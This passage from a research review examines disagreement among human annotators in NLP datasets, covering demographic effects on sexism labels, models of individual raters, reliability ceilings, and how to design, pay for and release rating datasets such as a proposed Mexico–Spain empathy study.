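Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, examined 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. They attribute 92% of the variance in labels to the tweets and about 8% to the raters' demographic traits. But they also report that the odds of a "sexist" label were 0.06 times as high for raters in Africa as for raters in Europe, and 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters.

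Both findings can be true because an odds ratio compares two kinds of rater on the same tweet, while a share of variance also depends on how many raters belong to each kind and how much the tweets differ. Tweets vary enormously in this model, so region could matter greatly for borderline tweets and hardly at all for the rest. If a European rater would label a tweet sexist 50% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.06 would reduce the probability to about 5%. For a tweet that is one standard deviation more sexist, it would reduce the probability only from 99.7% to about 95%. Only 40 of about 650 raters lived in Africa, so even a large difference for them adds little to the total variance.

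The figure of 92% is itself misleading, because it combines three sources of variation:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual rater | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Remainder, fixed by the type of model | 3.29 | 8% |

The tweet alone accounts for about 79% of the variance. The other 8% comes from a constant used in this type of regression (π²/3), and demographic traits are not part of the calculation. The published coefficients and numbers of raters imply that living in Africa and being Black together account for roughly 0.3% of the variance.

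The regional effect is also much less certain than it looks. All 35 Black raters lived in Africa, but only five White raters did. The odds ratio of 0.06 therefore compares those five with White raters in Europe, and the ratio of 5.5 compares Black raters in Africa with the same five. Mohammadi and colleagues also gave extra weight to rare kinds of rater, which makes the result depend even more on these five. For Black raters in Africa compared with White raters in Europe, the two effects partly cancel out, giving an odds ratio of 0.31. This difference is still sizeable, but the data can't show whether it comes from region or race.

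### Which traits predict best, and for which texts

People reveal more about themselves in conversation than a demographic questionnaire asks. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used these disclosures to predict verdicts on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, the kind of post Lourie and colleagues collected. The data contain 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 people, who had also written 3.6 million other comments in the same forum. The researchers sorted statements in these comments into four types and gave a model up to five comments of one type at a time.

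| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Relationships, such as family and friends | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Experiences, such as jobs, hobbies and possessions | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Demographics and other statements of identity | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| The five comments most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |

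About 70% of verdicts clear the person who asked, so a model could reach 70% accuracy by always giving that answer. F1, averaged here over the two verdicts, is a better measure because the same strategy would score only about 41. Demographic statements had the highest F1 of the four types, but five random comments did almost as well. The demographic category was also broad, and included one person's description of themselves as an omnivore.

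The five most similar comments helped prediction most, and three quarters of such comments fit none of the four types. Someone who has written about a quarrel over wedding costs has probably shown how they would judge another such quarrel. Some of these comments may contain verdicts on similar disputes, in which case the model is learning from past judgements rather than from background. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a rater's other labels are more informative than their traits.

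Raters' attitudes to the topic come next, although some of the evidence is nearly circular. Maurer and colleagues tested whether up to 19 rater characteristics affected the labels in four datasets of harmful language. In one dataset, only two characteristics mattered by themselves in all three samples tested. These were whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed, and both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic. A rater's general view of whether toxic comments are a problem mattered only in combination with other answers.

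Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE raters into two halves. Among moral values, concern for care had an effect in both halves. In a separate hate speech dataset, as in POPQUORN, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself.

Experience may matter when it resembles events in the text, as it seemed to in *HEART-felt Narratives*. Most experiences in the Reddit data had no such link to the post. Henderson and colleagues give the example of owning five cats, which is unlikely to affect a verdict on a family inheritance.

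Demographic traits also seem to predict labels best when they match the subject of the text. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which effects were strongest in such cases, as when LGBTQ raters assessed homophobic comments. In D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women gave higher scores to comments containing slurs about prostitution. They also cite a study in which conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, and African American English more toxic.

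These combinations are easy to find by chance because there are so many to test. When the raters in D3CODE were split randomly into two halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to misspellings and slang, but they had by chance received more such texts, which they tended to rate as not hateful.

Chen and colleagues found that demographic details barely improved predictions of empathy, and language and country accounted for little of the variation in the story morals Wu and Piper studied. Neither study tested whether raters' traits matter more when they relate to the story's subject, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for empathy and story morals. For example, parents and people without children might give similar answers for most stories but draw different morals from one about a father who misses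 his daughter's wedding.

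## Building datasets and training models when raters disagree

Manzoor and colleagues tried to train the small language model Llama-3-8B to score empathic similarity. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's roughly eight billion weights, on the 1,500 training pairs of EmpathicStories. On 400 new story pairs, the model's scores correlated with the gold labels at only 0.03. GPT-4o reached 0.44 without training on the dataset.

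The fine-tuned model had learned only how common each score was and did not use the stories to predict scores. For every story pair, it assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 4. The average probability it gave to a score of 4 was 5.8% when the gold label was 1 and 6.2% when the gold label was 4, both close to the 5.7% of training labels that were 4.

Manzoor and colleagues suspect that the raters disagreed too much for the model to find a pattern. Their other results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation:

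| Model | Training on EmpathicStories | Correlation with test labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuned | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | A small set of added weights | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Added weights, with written explanations | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | All weights | 0.03 |

RoBERTa-base, a much older and smaller model, learned from the same scores. Llama failed even on the pairs it was trained on. A model of its size can usually memorise even arbitrary labels if it is trained on them enough times, but Llama was trained on each pair only twice. Unsuitable training settings are therefore a more likely cause of the 0.03 result than noisy labels, though noise would have slowed the learning.

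The written explanations may also have been flawed, because a larger Llama model generated them to justify the gold labels and would have produced reasons for careless scores as well as thoughtful ones.

### The highest score a model could reach

Manzoor and colleagues also wondered why no model exceeded 0.5, and here disagreement between raters is a good explanation. Each gold label is the average of two crowdworkers' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average, meaning the share of its variation that reflects what raters have in common:

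reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* reports an alpha of 0.17 for empathy in the test set. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, the average of two has a reliability of 0.34 / 1.17, or 0.29. A model that perfectly predicted the part of the ratings that raters have in common would correlate with the gold labels at 0.54, the square root of 0.29.

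| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o's correlation of 0.44 with the gold labels is about four fifths of the maximum. By the formula used above for the Urdu raters, a third crowdworker's ratings would correlate with those labels at only 0.22, so GPT-4o predicted them about twice as well as another person probably would. A model can predict an average rating better than one rater predicts another, so agreement between raters is too strict an upper limit for a model, although Manzoor and colleagues treat it as one.

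The ceiling is uncertain. With 400 story pairs, an alpha of 0.17 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.26, which puts the ceiling between 0.37 and 0.65. The ceiling also applies only to the test. A model can still learn something useful from noisy labels, as the trained model did when it found stories that people empathised with more.

### Whose average?

Adding raters makes an average more stable, but the average still describes only the kind of people who took part. If the true average scores in two countries correlate at 0.8, a model that perfectly predicted the first country's average would correlate with the second country's at no more than 0.8, even with a thousand raters per story.

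In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts' labels with crowdworkers'. In 10,461 comparisons, two experts and two crowdworkers had judged which of two chatbot answers was better, or called a tie. In 2,885 of these, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups still gave different labels in 23.6% of the 2,885 and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

Chance could produce these figures even if the groups think alike. Suppose that in every comparison, 66% of all raters, expert or not, would choose one label, and 17% would choose each of the other two. Two raters would agree 49% of the time, about as often as Jha's experts did. Two unanimous pairs of raters would then give different labels 21% of the time and opposite winners 10% of the time, even though all the raters came from the same population. A second pair of experts for each comparison would have provided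 a baseline for how often pairs from the same group differ.

Jha's other results are better evidence that the choice of raters matters. Three language models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. When rating supportive replies, crowdworkers also agreed with the people who had asked for help more than the experts did.

The two groups' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order. But Jha estimates that switching from one group's labels to the other's would change the order 28% of the time with six chatbots and 86% of the time with ten, because a longer list has more near-ties.

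### Models that learn each rater's labels

A model can also predict each rater's label. Ren and colleagues built one for the moral concerns in the Twitter corpus, whose raters often disagreed. For each moral foundation, it predicts whether a given rater would choose the virtue, the vice or neither.

A language model called BERT first turns the tweet into a list of 768 numbers, *h*, which is the same for all raters. In the simpler version, a shared layer turns *h* into a score for each of the three labels, and the model adds a bias for rater *j*:

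scores for rater j = Wh + b + Bⱼ

All raters share the weights *W* and *b*, while *Bⱼ* contains three numbers specific to rater *j*. The model then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

Suppose the shared scores for a tweet are 1.0 for care, 0 for harm and 0.8 for neither. The probabilities are 46%, 17% and 37%, so the model predicts care. For a rater whose biases are −0.5 for care, 0 for harm and +0.5 for neither, the probabilities become 26%, 16% and 58%, and the prediction changes to neither.

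A bias shifts a rater's scores by the same amount for every tweet. It can't represent someone who readily sees care in tweets about a hurricane but not in tweets about an election. In the second version, each rater therefore has a linear layer. The model first compresses *h* into 256 numbers, *z*, and then applies that rater's own weights:

scores for rater j = Wⱼz + bⱼ

| Model | Numbers learned per rater | Macro F1 (out of 100) |
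|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every rater | 0 | 62.6 |
| Bias for each rater | 3 | 66.8 |
| Linear layer for each rater | 771 | 72.8 |

Macro F1 here is the average F1 over the three labels and the five foundations. The first model was bound to do worse, because a single prediction must be wrong for at least one rater whenever raters disagree. The gain from the bias may reflect little more than how often each rater uses each label, because the model did about equally well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with figures calculated from those frequencies. The further gain from the linear layer is more interesting, because it suggests that raters differ predictably over which tweets express a concern.

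Each rater's linear layer needs many labels from that rater. Ren and colleagues' raters each contributed more than 5,000 sets of labels on average. Raters in many crowdsourced datasets label only a few dozen texts, which was too few for separate layers to work well in Zhang and Çöltekin's comparison. A new rater has no layer, so the model can't make a personal prediction until that person has labelled some texts.

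A different problem arises when raters label few of the same texts. To predict the majority label, Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 raters, and the version with linear layers did clearly worse than the one with biases. They suggest that many of these predictions concerned topics the rater had never labelled, such as a #MeToo tweet for a rater who had seen only tweets about hurricanes.

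A model of individual raters will also learn their mistakes. If a rater misunderstood the instructions and marks every mention of the police as an appeal to authority, the model will learn to predict this and its F1 will rise. Random slips are harder to learn, but a consistent misunderstanding looks the same in the labels as a real difference of opinion. Higher accuracy on individual labels therefore doesn't show that the labels are reasonable. Asking raters to explain a sample of their answers would help to distinguish misunderstandings from real disagreement.

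### Other things a model can predict

Xu and Jurgens sort models by whether they predict a consensus, each rater's label, a group's label or the distribution of labels. The oldest approach estimates every rater's error rate and infers a single true label. This suits questions with a right answer, but it treats a minority view as an error.

Models of individuals work better with few labels if they use partial pooling, which combines what is known about one rater with what is known about raters in general. Suppose that a rater's scores have so far been 0.6 points above other people's on the same texts. A partially pooled estimate multiplies this by a weight:

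weight = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of labels the rater has given, σ² is the variance of their scores around their usual level, and τ² is the variance of usual levels between raters. If σ² is four times τ², the weight is 0.5 after four labels, and the model would estimate that the rater scores 0.3 points high. After 36 labels, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate would be 0.54 points. For a new rater, the model would start from the general average. Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful models use some form of partial pooling.

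Predicting labels by group makes the choice of raters explicit. In jury learning, the user specifies the make-up of a panel and the model predicts how its members would vote. But the earlier evidence on demographic traits suggests that these predictions may be a poor guide to how real people with the same traits would vote on a particular text.

To predict the spread of labels, a model can train on the share of raters who chose each one. The usual penalty is cross-entropy:

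penalty = −Σ (share of raters × ln(predicted probability))

Gold labels that record only the majority answer train a model to be confident about texts on which people disagree. If raters split 60 to 40, giving the majority label a probability of 95% has a lower cross-entropy penalty than giving it 60% (0.05 against 0.51). When the penalty is calculated from the full split, the 60% prediction has the lower penalty (0.67 against 1.23). However, shares from three raters are too rough to test such predictions well. When the true share is 60%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with three raters and 11 points with 20.

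*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest that tested how well models predict the distribution of labels for each text and the label from each rater. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of labels and had it predict individual raters' answers. Combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the distribution. Researchers can't recover individual labels from averages, so a dataset has to include each rater's labels to support both kinds of prediction.

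### Choosing raters and texts

Dataset builders must first decide whose judgement the labels should represent. A company that wants to know whether its replies make users feel understood should ask people who have received such replies. Röttger and colleagues point to a study of online harassment that asked women journalists to label messages aimed at them. They estimate that representing the opinions of a general population takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per text. One study they cite had 641 raters but only 15 texts.

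Narrators are the best judges of empathic similarity. The EmpathicStories paper acknowledges that asking outsiders to imagine two strangers' feelings is not ideal, and suggests collecting ratings from the narrators themselves.

Raters should normally read the full text if the labels are meant to describe it, since summaries can overstate agreement. Summaries also affect how well models appear to perform. GPT-4o's correlation with the empathy labels fell from 0.44 to 0.35 when it read the full stories instead of summaries, probably because the crowdworkers had scored summaries.

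Saving reading time can justify using summaries of novels, and Hatzel and colleagues used plot summaries partly to cover more stories. It is a weaker reason to summarize personal stories, because those in EmpathicStories average 235 words and two of them take about two minutes to read.

### Scores or comparisons

Asking raters which of two stories is more like a third avoids differences in response style. Hatzel and colleagues add that it is hard to define the points on a scale so that everyone uses them the same way.

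Raters still disagree when they compare stories instead of scoring them. Alpha was 0.33 in their data, and two teams in the contest found 0.31 and 0.32 when they relabelled small samples. The comparisons were deliberately hard, so these figures can't show whether raters would have agreed more or less if they had scored the same stories. A pilot study could test this by giving the same raters both tasks.

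Even with comparisons, Hatzel and colleagues estimate that at most 89% of their final labels are correct, assuming that each comparison has a correct answer. The best system matched 78% of the labels, which is also the estimated accuracy of a single rater. On comparisons where the first two raters had disagreed, systems matched the final label 60% of the time, compared with 68% on the rest.

Comparisons can show that Anna would relate to Alex more than to Brian, but not whether she would relate to either of them. A dataset that needs both kinds of information should include both comparisons and separate ratings of each option. Each rater should see the two options in a random order, because Hatzel and colleagues showed all their raters the same order and the raters favoured the first option.

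### Training and pay

Rater training should explain the task, the scale and any facts that raters may lack. If the aim is to record opinions, it should not teach raters which answer to give in unclear cases. Raters applying a policy need detailed rules, not just a short definition.

Pay also affects quality. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that some raters choose their labels to earn as much as possible. Manzoor and colleagues paid their Urdu raters one UAE dirham (about 27 US cents) per story pair, or about $5.40 an hour at three minutes per pair. Hatzel and colleagues paid raters at least twice their local minimum wage and limited how many tasks each could do in a day.

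### How many raters, and how much overlap

With a fixed budget, more raters per text means fewer texts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using simulations based on real ratings. They simulated one model that answered as the raters did and another with 30% of its answers altered at random, and examined how many labels a test needs to detect that the first model is better.

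The best number of raters per text depends on whether the test accounts for the same person rating many texts, which the first analysis of POPQUORN did not do. In a dataset of chatbot conversations, accounting for this raised the best number from 40 to 100 for two measures that compare distributions of labels.

That result may not hold for real models. With a budget of 1,000 labels, 100 raters per text leaves only ten texts. Ten are enough in the simulation because the worse model's errors are spread evenly, but a real model may fail mainly on sarcasm or on stories about grief, and ten texts could easily include neither.

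Pandita and colleagues also simulated a common arrangement in which separate groups of raters each label a batch of 20 comments. Under this arrangement, the budget needed for some measures rose from 500 to 2,500 labels, though they tested so few budget sizes that the true increase could be between twofold and tenfold. One rater per comment was enough for accuracy on the majority label in this dataset, so collecting many ratings per comment is not always the best use of money.

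*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) recommends up to 20 raters per text for finding out whether opinions split along group lines, and finds little improvement beyond that. This is a reasonable target for test texts. Training texts can have fewer raters because a model can average out some of the noise by learning from many examples.

Having more raters per item can also make it much easier to tell a weak model from unreliable labels. With 800 labels, a test set could have 400 story pairs with two raters each or 100 pairs with eight. If one rater's reliability is 0.17 and the ceiling is known, both designs measure how closely a model follows the shared view with about equal precision. But the ceiling is less certain with two raters. It could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with between about 0.69 and 0.85 with eight.

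All raters should label some of the same texts, to avoid the problem that separate groups of raters caused in the Twitter corpus. A few dozen shared texts would add little to the cost.

### What to record and release

Every rater needs a random identification number that stays the same throughout the dataset. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a text was rated offensive because of its content or because the rater was strict. Jha had to exclude two of four collections of chatbot ratings, one because no two people had rated the same conversation and the other because it contained only averages, with no rater identities.

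Recording the order of the answers and repeating a few texts also help to reveal fatigue and inconsistency. For comparisons between countries, researchers should record where each person grew up and their first language as well as where they live now. Other personal questions should have a specific purpose. Researchers building a dataset of stories about parenthood might ask whether raters have children, but general demographic traits predict individual labels too poorly to justify collecting them by default.

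Each extra trait recorded also makes raters easier to identify, especially when combined with their opinions on religion or politics. Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic data can misrepresent people and that models may stereotype small groups. Researchers can make raters harder to identify by using broad age bands and merging categories until several raters share each combination of traits. They can also restrict access to more detailed information and let raters decline any question.

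The public release should contain the individual labels, the exact text that raters saw, the instructions, and a description of how the researchers recruited and paid the raters. It can also include a gold label for convenience, with the rule used to produce it. Hatzel and colleagues released their raters' individual labels and comments, so others can check why an answer was disputed.

### An empathy dataset in two countries

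Suppose that researchers want to know whether people in Mexico and Spain judge empathic similarity differently, and to test models against both. Because both groups can read the same Spanish texts, translation can't cause a difference between them. The dataset could look like this:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Stories | 260 personal stories of about 235 words, half from each country |
| Pairs | 260 pairs, with every story in two of them; some from one country and some mixed |
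| Raters | 60 in each country, recruited in the same way |
| Shared pairs | 20 pairs that all 120 raters score |
| Other pairs | 240 pairs, each scored by ten raters from each country |
| Repeats | Ten pairs that each rater scores again a few weeks later |

Each rater would give 70 empathy scores: 20 for the shared pairs, 40 for other pairs and ten repeats. At three minutes per pair, this would take three and a half hours, which the researchers should divide into short sessions. Each rater would also make ten comparisons, each among three stories they had already read.

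The writers would also read the two stories paired with their own and rate how much they empathise with each narrator. These ratings come closest to what empathic similarity is supposed to measure, and they would show whether Mexican raters predict the feelings of Mexican narrators better than Spanish raters do, which agreement between raters can't show.

To test for a difference between the countries, the researchers would correlate the Mexican and Spanish averages across the 240 pairs. If one rater's reliability is 0.17, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.67. The two averages should then correlate at about 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.73, if the countries differ no more than two panels from the same country would. A correlation of 0.45 would be good evidence that the countries disagree about which narrators are alike. Full stories may produce a different reliability, so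 the benchmark of 0.67 should be replaced with one based on agreement within each country in the new data.

Raters in one country may also give higher scores overall. If raters' usual scores have a standard deviation of half a point, a study with 60 raters per country would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a quarter of a point between countries. If the countries' scores differ but their raters' choices in the three-story comparisons match, the gap more likely reflects response style or general generosity than a different idea of which experiences are similar.

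To test models, the researchers could set aside 60 story pairs and 12 raters from each country. Predictions for those raters would show whether a model had learned anything that applies to new people. The dataset is too small to train a large model from scratch, so it would help to add 1,000 story pairs, each scored by one rater from each country. This would add only 2,000 scores to the original 8,400.

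The public version would group raters by three age bands and two genders, giving six groups per country with about ten raters in each, though the researchers would have to merge any small groups. The stories pose a greater privacy risk than the ratings, because a reader might recognise a family quarrel or an illness. The writers should approve the final text before its release and be able to withdraw it.

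### When a product needs one rule

Some systems have to act on a single answer. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and it should make the same decision for two people who write the same thing. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend prescriptive labels for content moderation.

A written rule also lets people see which belief the system applies and object to it, unless the company keeps the rule secret. According to Röttger and colleagues, the public learned in 2021 of Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators from a whistleblower. A majority vote is even harder to challenge than a secret rule, because it depends on the unstated standards of whoever happened to label the text.

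Writing the rule involves choosing between people's views, and the people it affects should have a say. Individual labels can inform that choice. Suppose a health service wants its doctors to acknowledge distress whenever a patient's message calls for it. A majority vote would miss a message that only 20% of patients would find distressing to write, but the service could decide that 20% is enough to call for acknowledgement. It would then need a large enough panel of raters, because five raters would all miss the distress in such a message 33% of the time, compared with about 1% for 20 raters.

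The service could then train its model to apply the 20% rule consistently. The labels would record a policy about when to offer sympathy, so researchers should not reuse them as evidence that most patients would have felt distressed.
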